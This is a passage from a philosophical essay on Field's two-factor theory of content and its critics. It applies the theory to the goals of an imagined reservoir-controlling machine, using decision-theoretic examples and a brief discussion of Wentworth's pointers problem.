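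The schema also applies to an inner sentence. For "The reservoir is full of water", x is the reservoir, R is the relation of being full of something, and y is whatever liquid "water" stands for. (We can harmlessly count a kind of liquid as an object.) If Putnam is right about the twins, y is H2O for the machine on Earth and XYZ for its copy.

### Why Field keeps reference apart from role

Field thought that a theory of conceptual role couldn't properly answer questions about how language relates to the world. Twin Earth is one reason to agree with him, and Edwards gives a simpler one. If Block and Edwards each think "I am in danger of being run over", the thought plays the same role for both, and each jumps out of the way. But each thought is true if its own thinker is in danger, and we couldn't learn which person that is from the role alone.

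Colin McGinn's reason, which Edwards also reports, is that representations can be inaccurate. This makes sense only if something fixes what a representation represents independently of how it represents it. Otherwise, we could describe any inaccurate picture of one thing as an accurate picture of something else. The reservoir machine might have a high credence that its water is fresh when the water is salty. The machine is wrong only if "water" still refers to the salty liquid in front of it.

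Separating the factors also gives Field a two-part account of belief. A person believes that snow is white if there is an inner sentence S such that the person believes* S and S means that snow is white. Believing* is a purely internal relation, a matter of how the person uses S in reasoning and deciding. The meaning of S includes its truth conditions, which depend on the outside world. A drawback of this separation is that one factor can vary without the other.

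### Other people's beliefs as instruments

None of this shows that we need to give inner sentences truth conditions. The expected-utility calculations for the reservoir machine did not use the notion of truth. If credences and utilities are enough to explain what an agent does, we need some other reason to add truth conditions.

Field's answer starts from an example in the 1972 paper. A friend comes back from Alabama and reports a foot of snow on the ground. We would have thought this very unlikely. But the friend can recognize snow and has no reason to lie, so we use him as a kind of instrument for finding out about Alabama, concluding first that what he said is probably true and then that there probably was a foot of snow.

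In "Mental Representation" (1978), Field applies this to thoughts. He says we hold a theory that people's beliefs are "in many circumstances, reliable indicators about the world" (quoted in Edwards), and he thinks we can state this theory only by using the notion of truth. Similarly, an engineer who can read the reservoir machine's credences but can't see the reservoir can use the generalization that when the machine has a high credence in a sentence about the water level, the sentence is usually true. Without the word "true", the engineer would have to state a separate correlation for every sentence in the machine's language.

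Reference matters because a person's reliability varies with the topic. Koons gives the example of someone who is an expert on Bronze Age Greece but unreliable about other matters. To say which of this person's beliefs we should trust, we have to sort them by what they are about.

Stephen Schiffer supported the argument in 1981 and extended it. He granted that conceptual roles would completely explain behavior if we had easy access to all the relevant facts about the environment, but we don't. Suppose a neighbor sets off for a spring whose location we don't know. We can still predict that she will come back with water, because her beliefs about where to find springs are usually true. Schiffer therefore held that truth conditions have a role in psychology as well as in gathering information.

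McGinn objected that the argument depends on two contingent facts, that we want knowledge of the world and that other people's beliefs are a good source of it. If either were false, we would have no reason to ascribe truth conditions. Field accepts that his reason is contingent, but McGinn has a point. If all the machine's gauges rusted, nobody would consult it about the water level any more, yet we would naturally say that its sentences about the level had become false, and they can be false only if they still have truth conditions. So usefulness to others may explain why we ascribe truth conditions, but it probably doesn't explain what gives a sentence the truth conditions it has.

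McGinn himself proposed that reference belongs to speech, because speakers intend to convey information about the world. Beliefs would then be about things only in some looser way. Edwards replies that a speaker has to use the inner language to form the intention to refer to something, so the inner language must already be able to pick that thing out. McGinn's proposal would also be of little help with the reservoir machine, which has a goal but never talks to anyone.

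### Schiffer's change of mind

By 1987 Schiffer had turned against the argument. His new objection starts from the many ways to assign truth conditions to a person's inner sentences, each of which gives a candidate for the person's truth predicate. Field's theory of reliability was supposed to select the correct one. But people are wrong about many things, so the most we can say is that their beliefs are true under optimal conditions. Schiffer argues that nobody can suitably specify those conditions.

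This can go wrong when the gauge sticks. Suppose the machine is confident on 500 nights that its reservoir is full, but on 10 of those nights it is wrong because the gauge is stuck.

| "The reservoir is full" is true when | All 500 nights | The 490 nights with a working gauge |
|---|---|---|
| the reservoir is full | right 490 times | right 490 times |
| the gauge reads full | right 500 times | right 490 times |

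If we count every night, the machine is more reliable on the wrong assignment. If we leave out the nights when the gauge stuck, the two assignments tie. Leaving those nights out requires a reason, and saying that the machine was wrong about the water assumes that its sentence was about the water and not the gauge.

Edwards considers other definitions of optimal conditions. They can't be conditions in which the person knows everything, because human minds are finite and an idealized human mind should be too. Nor can they be the conditions that matter for survival, since much of what people can know makes no difference to survival. There are also cases like Kripke's "quus", an operation that gives the same answers as addition for small numbers and the answer 5 for larger ones. Someone who has only ever added small numbers is equally reliable whether "plus" stands for addition or quus.

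Schiffer (1987) concludes that there can be no correct positive theory of how words or thoughts represent, and calls this the "no-theory theory of meaning and content". That seems to go further than the argument supports. The argument is strong against using reliability alone to select truth conditions, but it doesn't rule out selecting them by causal history, as Field had hoped to do in 1972. But Field had only described the kind of theory he wanted, and the gauge is part of the causal history too.

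### Newton's "mass"

Even with a good causal theory, some words might not refer to exactly one thing. In 1973 Field argued that "mass", as Newtonian physicists used it, was such a word. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his view was that there can be no fact of the matter about which of two things a term refers to, so that it "partially" refers to both.

In special relativity there are two quantities that Newton's word might stand for. A body's rest mass $m_0$ is the same at every speed. Its relativistic mass grows with its speed v, where c is the speed of light:

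$$m=\frac{m_0}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}}$$

At 60 percent of the speed of light, a body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. At Earth's orbital speed, the two quantities differ by only about five parts in a billion, so no Newtonian had ever measured one rather than the other. Newtonian theory doesn't settle which one "mass" referred to either, because each quantity satisfies only part of the theory.

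| Newtonian sentence | If "mass" is rest mass | If "mass" is relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| A body's mass doesn't depend on its speed | true | false |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | false | true |
| The Earth has more mass than the Moon | true | true |

Koons explains that, under partial reference, "mass" partly stands for each quantity. Sentences true on both readings are wholly true, and those true on only one are partly true. Field can then say that physicists kept the wholly true parts of Newton's theory and improved on the partly true ones. This opposes Thomas Kuhn's claim that we can't compare scientific concepts from before and after a revolution. Koons thinks Field's paper is great, "despite the fact that its author has now disowned it".

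The indeterminacy here is mild, and Field has a specific scientific reason for it. (Putnam's permutation argument, which would make the reference of nearly every word indeterminate, is a much bigger threat.)

### Field's later view

By 1994 Field had come to favor deflationism about truth and reference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth*, traditional theories of truth try to explain why "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white by describing a substantive property of truth. Deflationists don't think any such property is needed, and treat equivalences like this one as basic or as following directly from how the word "true" works.

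On Field's version, calling a sentence true, as one understands it oneself, is "fully cognitively equivalent" to asserting it. *Against Disquotation* explains this as meaning, roughly, that believing or desiring either one has the same significance for a person's behavior. "True" is still useful because it lets us say "Everything she told me is true" without repeating everything she said. Field treats "refers" similarly. On his account, "Beethoven" refers to Beethoven, and no causal relation has to explain this.

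Koons reports that Field, in a postscript to the 1972 paper, withdrew his demand for a physical explanation of truth and reference. Field had come to think that a physicalist need only explain properties that help cause or explain something, and that truth and reference do neither. He remained a physicalist but rejected the comparison between reference and valence, because valence explains how chemicals combine, while on his later view reference doesn't explain anything people do.

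Some of the second factor survives as correlations between inner states and the surroundings. In a review of *Truth and the Absence of Fact*, Fumerton describes Field as replacing truth conditions with inferential role and these correlations, called "indication relations". One example is the correlation between the reservoir machine's credence that the pressure is falling and the actual pressure. Engineers can measure these physical correlations, but together they don't make up a single relation of reference. To say what the machine's "water" refers to, an engineer has to translate it into a word of their own and then apply the schema for that word. Translating it as "water" and as "liquid with this density and conductivity" gives different answers, and for the deflationist, no further fact about reference determines which is correct.

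Critics have found this unsatisfying. Fumerton complains that deflationists have nothing to say about how one thing represents another, and that "'p', when it means that p, means that p" is trivial. Koons returns to reliability with a more specific objection. Suppose someone is reliable about Plato's teacher, Socrates. A deflationist might try to express this without "refers" by saying that if the person believes something whose English translation includes the phrase "teacher of Plato", it is true. But the person might know a great deal about Socrates's early life and have no beliefs about Plato at all. We want to trust all of this person's beliefs about Socrates, whatever words they contain, and it's hard to see how to say so without talking about reference. Koons says that Field never answers this argument. The argument is strong, but it shows that we need to talk about reference without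 explaining what reference is.

### From truth to satisfaction

Field's account of belief carries over easily to desire. A person wants the reservoir to be full if there is an inner sentence S that the person wants* to be true and S means that the reservoir is full. Fumerton objects to treating beliefs and desires as relations to sentences, because it would be very odd to desire a sentence. But the sentence only represents what the person wants. On Field's later view, wanting it to be true that the reservoir is full is no different, for the purposes of behavior, from wanting the reservoir to be full.

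Beliefs and desires differ in what should change when they don't match the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains that a belief is supposed to fit the world, while the world is supposed to fit a desire. A belief is true if the world is as the person believes it to be, and a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the person wants it to be. If the reservoir is low, a machine that believes the reservoir is full should lower its credence, but a machine that wants it to be full should open the valve.

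The truth conditions of a goal sentence are the satisfaction conditions of the goal. The reservoir machine's goal is satisfied if and only if there are objects x and y and a relation R such that "the reservoir" stands for x, "water" stands for y, "is full of" stands for R, and x comes to bear R to y. The machine's credence in the sentence is not part of this condition.

Any indeterminacy in the words carries over to the target. Suppose a machine with a Newtonian world model has the goal of keeping a probe's mass below 1.1 kilograms, and the probe has a rest mass of 1 kilogram. At everyday speeds, the goal is satisfied whether "mass" means rest mass or relativistic mass. At 60 percent of the speed of light, it is satisfied only if "mass" means rest mass. If Field was right in 1973, there is no fact about which of the two masses the machine was aiming to limit.

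## The case for credences as the internal side of a goal

If Field's account of belief extends to desire, an agent whose goal is to fill the reservoir wants* an inner sentence that means that the reservoir is full. Wanting*, like believing*, is an internal relation, and it concerns the sentence's role in the agent's decisions. The internal factor of the goal is then the sentence's place in the agent's credence function P, and the theory of reference determines the goal's target.

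Most of this comes from Field, who writes of "the sentences that people believe and desire" in a passage that Edwards quotes. But Field's criterion for sameness of role compares sentences only by their credences and leaves out desire. The claim that P supplies the internal side of a *goal* goes beyond that criterion.

The best argument for this step is that beliefs and goals have to share contents to work together. The reservoir machine opens its valve because it wants* "The reservoir is full of water" and gives that sentence a high credence on the supposition that the valve is open. If the sentence had one content when the machine wanted* it and another when the machine assigned it credences, the credences would be about something other than the machine's goal, and it would be a mystery why they led it to open the valve. So if P gives the internal content of a sentence the machine believes*,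 it should do the same for a sentence the machine wants*.

The extension also lets two goals differ even when they have the same target, as with a machine that treats "water" and "H2O" differently. Edwards considers the objection that someone might believe* only one of two sentences with the same truth conditions, and replies on Field's behalf that this result is desirable. The same is true of wanting*.

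### Same credences, same choices

If the credence function P and the utility function U together capture the internal side of an agent's goals, then two agents who share both should make the same choices. They do if they have matching options, use the same decision rule and break ties in the same way. Every term in the expected utility sum is the same for both agents, so the same act has the highest total.

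The choices match only if we describe them narrowly. The machine on Earth lets in H2O and its copy lets in XYZ, but both send the same signal to the valve. Block thinks narrow content is generally the better guide to what someone will decide, because wide content leaves out how the person conceives of things. But he allows exceptions. If people tend to avoid wide open spaces however they think of them, we can predict that Fred will take the city street instead of crossing a square, without knowing whether he thinks of the square as "that" or as "Copley Square".

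The condition about decision rules matters as well. In *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, Broome (1990) discusses two people, here called Ana and Ben, who think very much alike. Each must act nicely or nastily, and neither can influence the other. Ana gets 5 if both are nice, 1 if both are nasty, 7 if only she is nasty, and 0 if only she is nice.

Suppose Ana has a credence of 0.9 that Ben will do whatever she does. If she weights the outcomes by her credences conditional on each act, being nice is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5 and being nasty is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6, so she is nice. A causal decision theorist would object that Ana's act has no effect on Ben's, and that whatever Ben does, she gets more by being nasty. Two agents with these credences and utilities can therefore choose differently if they use different decision rules, and an agent's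 decision rule is a part of its inner workings that P and U don't include.

### Wanting and fearing the same thing

P alone does much less to determine how a machine acts. Suppose a second machine has the same credences as the first but the sign of every utility is reversed, so that a full reservoir with no spill is worth −10, an overflow −4 and a low reservoir 0. When its credence in rain is 0.25, opening the valve is worth −8.5 and keeping it shut is worth −2.5, so it keeps the valve shut. After the barometer falls, opening is worth −5.5 and keeping it shut −7.5, so it opens the valve. The first machine does the opposite on both nights.

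Since the machines share P, "The reservoir is full of water" has the same role for both. That is the right result, because one machine aims for the same outcome that the other aims to avoid. But P doesn't determine which machine has the sentence as its goal, or how much an overflow matters to it, so the utility function has to.

If the machines know their own habits, their credence functions do differ, because the first will expect to open the valve on dry nights and its opposite will expect to keep it shut. But the wanting still isn't part of P, since a forecasting program that had observed the first machine for a year could have the same credences about the valve without wanting anything.

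Block's conceptual role includes decision making, but this doesn't seem to remove the need for a separate utility function. Suppose the role of "The reservoir is full of water" includes what a machine does to bring this about. Then the sentence has different roles for the two machines, and when both become confident that the reservoir is full, they believe slightly different things. That seems wrong, since a farmer who wants rain and a walker who dreads it can surely believe the same forecast. Block could reply that the role consists in what the sentence *would* lead an agent to do if the agent wanted* it. The sentence then has the same role for both machines, but we can no longer tell from the role which machine wants* it, so we still need the utility function.

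The wider role is more plausible for some words. In a passage that Block quotes, Gilbert Harman says that a concept is the concept of danger partly because it is involved in thoughts that affect action. A machine could give "The dam is in danger" a high credence whenever it supposed that the dam was cracked, and never do anything about it. Harman would presumably deny that this machine had the concept of danger, and P can't represent the missing connection to action.

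### Reading credences off preferences

So far we have taken the machine's credences and utilities as separately given. Many decision theorists instead derive both from an agent's preferences. If P is derived this way, the internal side of a goal can be only as definite as the preferences make it.

Broome sets out a theory of this kind by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. The agent ranks sentences by how good it would be if they were true, and the theory assigns each sentence a credence and a utility. If A and B can't both be true, the utility of "A or B" is an average:

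$$U(A\vee B)=\frac{P(A)\,U(A)+P(B)\,U(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

We can infer the machine's credences from its preferences because of these averages. Suppose the machine is indifferent between A and B, which can't both be true, and ranks a third possibility, C, below both. If it prefers "A or C" to "B or C", it must think A more probable than B, because A raises the average more than B does.

Bolker's axioms require the ranking to be complete and continuous, and to place "A or B" somewhere between A and B. They also require the test for equal probability to give the same answer whichever third possibility we use. Every possibility must also divide into smaller ones, as "I go swimming" divides into swimming with cramp and swimming without it. Bolker proved that if an agent's preferences meet these conditions, some P and U represent them.

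But there is usually more than one such pair. Write v(A) for P(A) × U(A), and T for a sentence that is necessarily true. Given one pair, P and U, another pair represents the same preferences exactly when there are numbers a, b, c and d such that

$$v'=av+bP,\qquad P'=cv+dP,\qquad U'=\frac{aU+b}{cU+d}$$

with three conditions:

- $ad-bc>0$, which keeps the ranking from turning upside down.
- $c\,v(T)+d=1$, which makes the new credences add up to 1.
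- $c\,v(A)+d\,P(A)>0$ for every A except a contradiction, which keeps the new credences positive.

We can simplify this by choosing both utility scales so that T has a value of 0. Then b = 0 and d = 1, and the new pair is

$$P'(A)=P(A)\,(1+c\,U(A)),\qquad U'(A)=\frac{a\,U(A)}{1+c\,U(A)}$$

where a is positive and 1 + cU(A) is positive for every A except a contradiction.

Suppose a simpler machine's values depend only on whether its reservoir is full. A full reservoir has a value of 1, anything else has a value of −1, and the machine's credence that the reservoir is full is 0.5. If a = 1 and c = 1/2, the credence becomes 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, the value of a full reservoir becomes 1/1.5 = 2/3, and the value of one that isn't full becomes −1/0.5 = −2. The table adds two suppositions, whose values are calculated as averages.

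| Supposition | Credence that the reservoir is full | Value | New credence | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reservoir is full | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| The depth gauge reads high | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| None | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| The inlet valve is stuck shut | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.43 | −0.86 |
| The reservoir is not full | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The order from best to worst is the same in both value columns, and it would stay the same however many suppositions we added. This machine ranks sentences by how probable they make a full reservoir, and changing P to P′ preserves that order because it triples the odds of a full reservoir on every supposition (9 to 1 becomes 27 to 1, for example). Here c can be any number between −1 and 1, so the preferences are consistent with *any* credence in a full reservoir strictly between 0 and 1.

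By Field's criterion, the same pairs of sentences share a role under P and under P′. Bolker's axioms allow a credence of 0 only for contradictions, so if A can be true without B, we can suppose that it is. On that supposition, A has credence 1 and B has credence 0 under either function. However, the preferences do not fix the numbers, and in Field's version the role of a goal sentence is a pattern of numbers.

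(The ban on zero credences is awkward for Field in another way. Bolker defends it by saying that we can simply leave out whatever the agent gives no credence to. But Field needs people to be able to suppose things they are sure are false, such as the bluish tinge that distinguished snow from grass.)

The change can also turn an agent's choice into strange evidence about the world. The online essay *Probability is real and value is complex* imagines a traveler who must go left or right in one of two equally probable worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city, worth 1, and the right path leads to bandits, worth −1. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village, worth 0.5, and the left path leads to a swamp, worth −0.5. At first, the traveler's choice is no evidence about which world they are in. The essay then applies one of these transformations by drawing each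 event as an arrow, with its credence on the horizontal axis and v on the vertical axis, and rotating all the arrows by 30 degrees. Left is still the better choice, but the traveler's credence in Left World, given that they go left, has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.25.

One reader objected that if a traveler thinks the worlds are equally likely whichever path they take, their credences rule this out. That is a good objection if we already know the traveler has those credences, but we can't infer them from the preferences alone.

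Preferences do settle P if utilities have no upper or lower limit. Any c other than 0 would then make 1 + cU(A) negative for some sentence A, so c must be 0 and the credences can't change. But Broome points out that nobody has explained intuitively what makes preferences unlimited in this sense. It isn't enough that nothing is best and nothing is worst. There is also no obvious reason to think that a machine that wants a full reservoir has unlimited utilities.

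### A full reservoir on a wet night

Other theories determine credences more tightly because they use more preferences. In Leonard Savage's theory, agents also rank gambles that assign any outcome to any state of the world. Broome objects that some of these gambles are causally impossible, since nobody can make tomorrow's weather depend on a coin toss. But suppose the reservoir machine can rank them anyway. We can then test whether it has a higher credence in rain than in no rain by offering it two gambles. The first gives it a full reservoir if it rains and a low one if it doesn't, and the second gives it the reverse. With its original numbers, the first is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 and the second is worth 0.75 × 10 = 7.5. It prefers the second, which suggests that it has a lower credence in rain.

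This inference assumes that a full reservoir is worth the same on wet and dry nights. Without that assumption, we can raise the machine's credence in rain from 0.25 to 0.5 and keep every expected utility the same by halving all utilities on wet nights and multiplying all utilities on dry nights by 1.5.

| Credence in rain of 0.5 | No rain (0.5) | Rain (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Open the valve | full, no spill: 15 | full, but overflowing: 2 |
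| Keep it shut | low: 0 | full, no spill: 5 |

Opening the valve is worth 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 2 = 8.5, and keeping it shut is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, as before. The two gambles are still worth 2.5 and 7.5.

Watching the machine learn doesn't help tell the two versions apart either. On both versions, the barometer falls on 90 percent of wet nights and 10 percent of dry ones. When it falls, the new version's credence in rain rises to 0.9, so opening the valve is worth 3.3 and keeping it shut is worth 4.5. The original version's figures were 5.5 and 7.5, in the same proportion, so both keep the valve shut.

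We can multiply the credence in each state by any positive number, divide the utilities in that state by the same number, and rescale so that the credences add up to 1. Savage excludes this by requiring an outcome to have the same utility in every state. That assumption is often sensible but not always true. For example, a town might get more use from a full reservoir in dry weather.

### Credences inside the machine

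A natural response is to use more than preferences. In *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, Elliott adds a ranking of propositions by how confident the agent is in them. Under certain conditions, the preference and confidence rankings together determine a single probability function. If the machine is more confident that it will stay dry than that it will rain, the version with a credence of 0.5 is wrong. But the confidence ranking can't be inferred from the machine's choices, or the problem comes back.

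The obvious way to choose between the two versions is to look inside the machine. If one register holds 0.25 for rain, another holds 10 for a full reservoir, and the program multiplies them, then the machine's credence in rain is 0.25. The other version would have produced the same choices, but it isn't how this machine works. Chalmers describes two philosophical projects for working out what a person believes and desires that differ in the evidence they allow. In the 1970s, Donald Davidson allowed the interpreter only behavioral facts, while David Lewis allowed all the physical facts about the person. The rival pairs of credences and utilities are a serious problem for Davidson's interpreter, but Lewis's can look inside the machine. Field's talk of inner sentences belongs with Lewis's project.

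The draft paper *realism and representations in decision theory* emphasizes that even a unique credence function is unique only relative to a way of combining credences with utilities. One of its examples replaces P with 9P + 1. The machine's credence in rain would become 3.25 and its credence in no rain 7.75. If the machine then subtracts 1 from each before multiplying by the utilities, opening the valve is worth 6.75 × 10 + 2.25 × 4 = 76.5 and keeping it shut is worth 22.5. Both values are nine times the originals, so the choice is the same. This looks fairly harmless, like the difference between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Popper's rules fix a scale for Field anyway, since they require P(A|A) to be 1.

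A bigger practical difficulty is that no machine could have a register for everything in P. Block reports Harman's calculation that an agent who updates on thirty pieces of evidence needs about a billion conditional probabilities. A real machine would have to calculate most of its credences as needed, so P would summarize what its program would calculate. Whether trained systems contain anything like such a program is an empirical question.

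### Values as functions of latent variables

The closest counterpart to this picture in work on AI is John Wentworth's 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem*, which is about how an AI system could learn what people value. Wentworth represents a person as a Bayesian agent whose world model is a causal network, and the agent works out parts of the network only when it needs them. This is how someone can value the happiness of strangers they will never think about.

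Most variables in the network are latent. People infer trees, cars and other people from the light that reaches their eyes, and Wentworth's central claim is that the utility function takes such latent variables as inputs. The reservoir machine fits this description, since its utility depends on water. Wentworth then asks which things in the world, if any, correspond to the latent variables, and what "correspond" means. In Field's terms, a latent variable's place in the model belongs to the internal factor, and Wentworth is asking for a theory of reference.

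The network contains information that a list of credences leaves out. The same credences about a barometer needle and rain are compatible with two networks, one in which low pressure moves the needle and causes rain, and one in which the needle itself causes rain. Only an agent with the second network would push the needle down to end a drought. Field could include this difference in P, but only by giving the inner language sentences such as "If I pushed the needle down, it would rain".

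Wentworth also insists that people value the actual state of the world, not their estimate of it. In the essay's main example, an AI system shows someone pictures of different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds low if the news shows mass graves, but doesn't notice the killings in worlds where nobody reports them. The system concludes that the person prefers genocides to stay out of the news. It has learned what raises the person's *expected* utility, but the person wants nobody to be killed.

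An agent's behavior can't reveal how it values things it doesn't affect. Suppose the machine also gives a value of 100 to a distant lake's being full, and has a credence of 0.3 that it is. This adds 30 to the value of both acts, so opening the valve is worth 38.5 and keeping it shut is worth 32.5. The difference is still 6, so the machine still opens the valve. Watching the valve would never reveal that the machine values the lake's being full, though a complete ranking of sentences in Jeffrey's style would.

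Some latent variables may correspond to nothing. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. Wentworth calls talk of values "actually being satisfied" a "type error", because the values make sense only inside the person's model. That seems too strong. On Field's account, "The ghosts are happy" is true only if "the ghosts" stands for something. It doesn't, so this goal, like the witch-hunter's, is not satisfied, even though it has a place in the person's credences.

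## The case that one factor is enough

Field uses two theories to describe a goal, one for conceptual role and one for reference. Several philosophers think one theory is enough. Gilbert Harman extends conceptual role to include the things a thought is about. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore drop role and keep the connection to the world. David Chalmers keeps role and argues that, together with the facts about the thinker's surroundings, it determines reference.

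### Roles that reach into the world

Harman (1987), in *(Nonsolipsistic) conceptual role semantics*, agrees with Field that a concept gets its content from what it does in a person's thinking, but he thinks this role always involves relations to things in the world, including past and future things. For example, the concept of red has its content partly because of how it figures in the perception of red objects. Harman therefore considers the word "nonsolipsistic" in his title redundant. In the passages reprinted in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, he lists Field's 1977 paper among those that treat conceptual role as completely internal.

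This is a fair complaint about Field's function P. Suppose a technician swaps two cables in the reservoir machine, so that the thermometer now feeds the sentences about depth and the depth gauge feeds the sentences about temperature. Until new readings arrive, every conditional credence stays the same, and so does P. But the sentences that used to respond to depth now respond to temperature, and it would be strange if that didn't affect what they represent.

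*Reasoning, Meaning, and Mind* (Harman 1999) compares psychological explanation to explanation in biology. Both describe functions, and psychological functions mostly have to do with perceiving the environment and acting on it. Pain, for instance, serves as a kind of alarm system. It's hard to describe an alarm properly without mentioning what it warns of, and goals seem even harder to describe without mentioning the surroundings they are supposed to change.

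Harman also thinks that concepts have roles but whole thoughts usually don't. For example, the possible belief that you have bathed in Coca-Cola has a definite content but no regular use in anyone's thinking. Field can answer this objection more easily, because P assigns "I have bathed in Coca-Cola" a credence on every supposition, such as that you have just woken up in a brown bath, whether or not you ever consider the matter.

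Block tests Harman's view with a traveler from Earth who lands in a body of XYZ on Twin Earth. The traveler doesn't know that Twin Earth differs from Earth, and radios home, "Surrounded by water." If the role of "water" includes whatever the traveler's perception and action connect it with, the role now seems to involve XYZ, since that is what the traveler sees and touches, and the message is true. But Harman accepts Putnam's view that the message is false. According to Block, Harman's solution is to define the role by the normal context. The traveler normally uses "water" for H2O, so the word's role still involves H2O.

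Harman treats the word "elm" in a similar way. Someone who knows nothing that distinguishes elms from beeches can still use it to refer to elms. Harman therefore counts the word's role in the minds of experts who can tell the trees apart as part of its role for this person.

Block replies that these additions amount to a theory of reference. Suppose you overhear a conversation about Aristotle and misunderstand most of it. You can still refer to Aristotle, although most of what you believe about him is false. To explain this, Harman would have to extend the role of your word through the people you overheard and the chain of their sources back to Aristotle, which is the same chain that Kripke's causal account uses. The part of this role inside your skin is the conceptual role that Block already accepts. So if the part outside is a familiar theory of reference, the dispute between one factor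 and two is only verbal.

Block (1993) partly retracts this claim in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, arguing that the two theories are equivalent only if neither counts every inference as part of meaning. If a two-factor theory does count every inference, its inner factor can change with each change of opinion while the truth conditions stay the same, but Harman's single factor would most naturally change as a whole.

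I would add that it matters where we divide the inner factor from the outer one. The swapped cables are inside the machine, so Block's conceptual role, which begins with sensory input, includes them, but Field's P does not. If we use P as the inner factor, the theory of reference has to cover everything from the machine's sentences out through the cables and gauges. P is then only part of what exact duplicates share, because their cables are also connected in the same way.

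For a goal, the practical difference appears when the agent moves. Suppose the owners ship the reservoir machine to Twin Earth. Harman would say that its goal at first still requires H2O, since that is what the machine normally deals with. After the machine has spent enough years beside the new lake, XYZ presumably becomes normal and the goal requires XYZ instead. It is unclear when this happens, but a causal theory of reference has the same difficulty, so the problem doesn't favor either side. The two-factor theorist can add that one part of the goal never changed, and that this part explains why the machine opened its valve on the same readings throughout.

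### Brown cows

Fodor and Lepore, unlike Harman, argue in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* that conceptual role is the wrong kind of thing to be a meaning. Their argument relies on compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are put together. They regard it as non-negotiable. It explains how people can understand sentences they have never met before, and why a language that can express the thought that John loves Mary can also express the thought that Mary loves John. In *Why Compositionality Won't Go Away*, they call compositionality "the sovereign test for theories of lexical meaning" and say that practically all current theories fail it.

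Suppose you think that brown cows are dangerous. You will infer "It is dangerous" from "It is a brown cow", so this inference is part of the role of "brown cow". You make it because of a belief about brown cows, and you don't infer danger from "brown" or "cow" alone. The meaning of "brown cow" depends only on what "brown" and "cow" mean, whereas its role also depends on your beliefs about brown cows. Fodor and Lepore conclude that the meaning can't be the role.

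They apply the argument to Field by name. Suppose you believe that there are 10,000 cows and 10,000 brown things, that 10 things are both, and that 9 of these brown cows are dangerous but no other cow or brown thing is. Your credence that a randomly chosen cow is dangerous is 0.0009, and so is your credence that a randomly chosen brown thing is. For a brown cow it is 0.9. Now suppose instead that the brown cows are harmless, and that the only dangerous cows and brown things are 9 black cows and 9 brown bears. Your credences for cows and for brown things are still 0.0009, but your credence for brown cows is 0. So the credences about the parts don't determine the credence about the whole.

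Conjunctions show the same thing. If you have a credence of 0.5 in each of two sentences, your credence in both together can be anything from 0 to 0.5. It is 0 for "The coin landed heads" and "The coin landed tails". It is 0.25 for heads on two separate fair coins. It is 0.5 for "The coin landed heads" and "The coin did not land tails", if the coin can't land on its edge.

A defender of conceptual role might instead count only the inferences that meaning itself guarantees, such as the one from "brown cow" to "brown animal". Fodor and Lepore reply that this requires a distinction between analytic sentences, which are true because of what they mean, and synthetic ones, which are true because of how the world is. Many philosophers think Quine showed that there is no principled distinction between the two. The proposal also looks circular to Fodor and Lepore, since it explains meaning by analyticity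 and analyticity by meaning.

Field doesn't need to retreat, because in his theory a sentence's role includes a number for every supposition, not just a single number. Block uses an example about rattling snakes to point out how much this matters. Your credence that this cow is dangerous is only 0.0009, but on the supposition that it is brown, your credence is 0.9. So the role of "This cow is dangerous" already reflects your belief that brown cows are likely to be dangerous.

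In fact, whole roles do compose, because of Popper's product rule:

$$P(A\wedge B\mid C)=P(A\mid B\wedge C)\times P(B\mid C)$$

Both numbers on the right belong to the roles of A and B, since A's role includes its credence on the supposition B ∧ C, and B's role includes its credence on the supposition C. With the coins, P(A|B) is 0 for heads and tails on one coin, 0.5 for heads on two separate coins, and 1 for heads and not tails. Multiplying each by 0.5 gives the three different credences in the conjunction.

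One might worry that the result depends on which sentence B is and not only on its role, since B appears in a supposition. It doesn't. Let D be any other sentence with the same role as B. Because the order of a conjunction makes no difference,

$$P(A\wedge B\mid C)=P(B\mid A\wedge C)\times P(A\mid C)=P(D\mid A\wedge C)\times P(A\mid C)=P(A\wedge D\mid C)$$

So if we replace part of a conjunction with another sentence that has the same role, the conjunction keeps its role. The rule for negation gives the same result for negated sentences.

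This reply satisfies the formal principle without explaining how someone with a finite brain understands a new sentence, which was much of the reason for insisting on the principle. Block identifies a word's role with the roles of all the sentences that contain it, so the role of "cow" includes your credences about brown cows, cows on bridges and every other sort of cow. Block calls this "hyper-compositionality". You can get the role of a new sentence from the roles of its words, but only by looking it up in an enormous list that already contains it. Block accepts that explaining how people understand new sentences requires a further theory of how they represent the meanings of words and combine them.

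Such a theory is easier to find for some machines. Suppose a machine's world model has thirty yes-or-no variables, which gives more than a billion possible combinations. If the model is a causal network in which each variable depends directly on at most two others, it needs to store at most four numbers for each variable, or 120 in all. The machine can calculate any credence about the variables from those numbers, so the network, and not P, explains where its credences in new combinations come from. But this doesn't explain the John and Mary case, because a network could have a variable for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John". We need Field's other assumption, that inner sentences have parts, to explain that case.

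Fodor and Lepore also think it preposterous to count every inference as part of meaning, because a sentence like "Brown cows are dangerous" would then be analytic for anyone who believed it. Block answers that a role can't make a sentence true. Suppose Richard Feynman's counterpart on Twin Earth is only a front man for a shy genius who feeds him his lines. "Feynman was a genius" has the same role for Block and his twin, but only Block speaks truly when he says it. This answer is especially natural on Field's version, since a sentence can be false even when someone has a credence of 0.9 in it.

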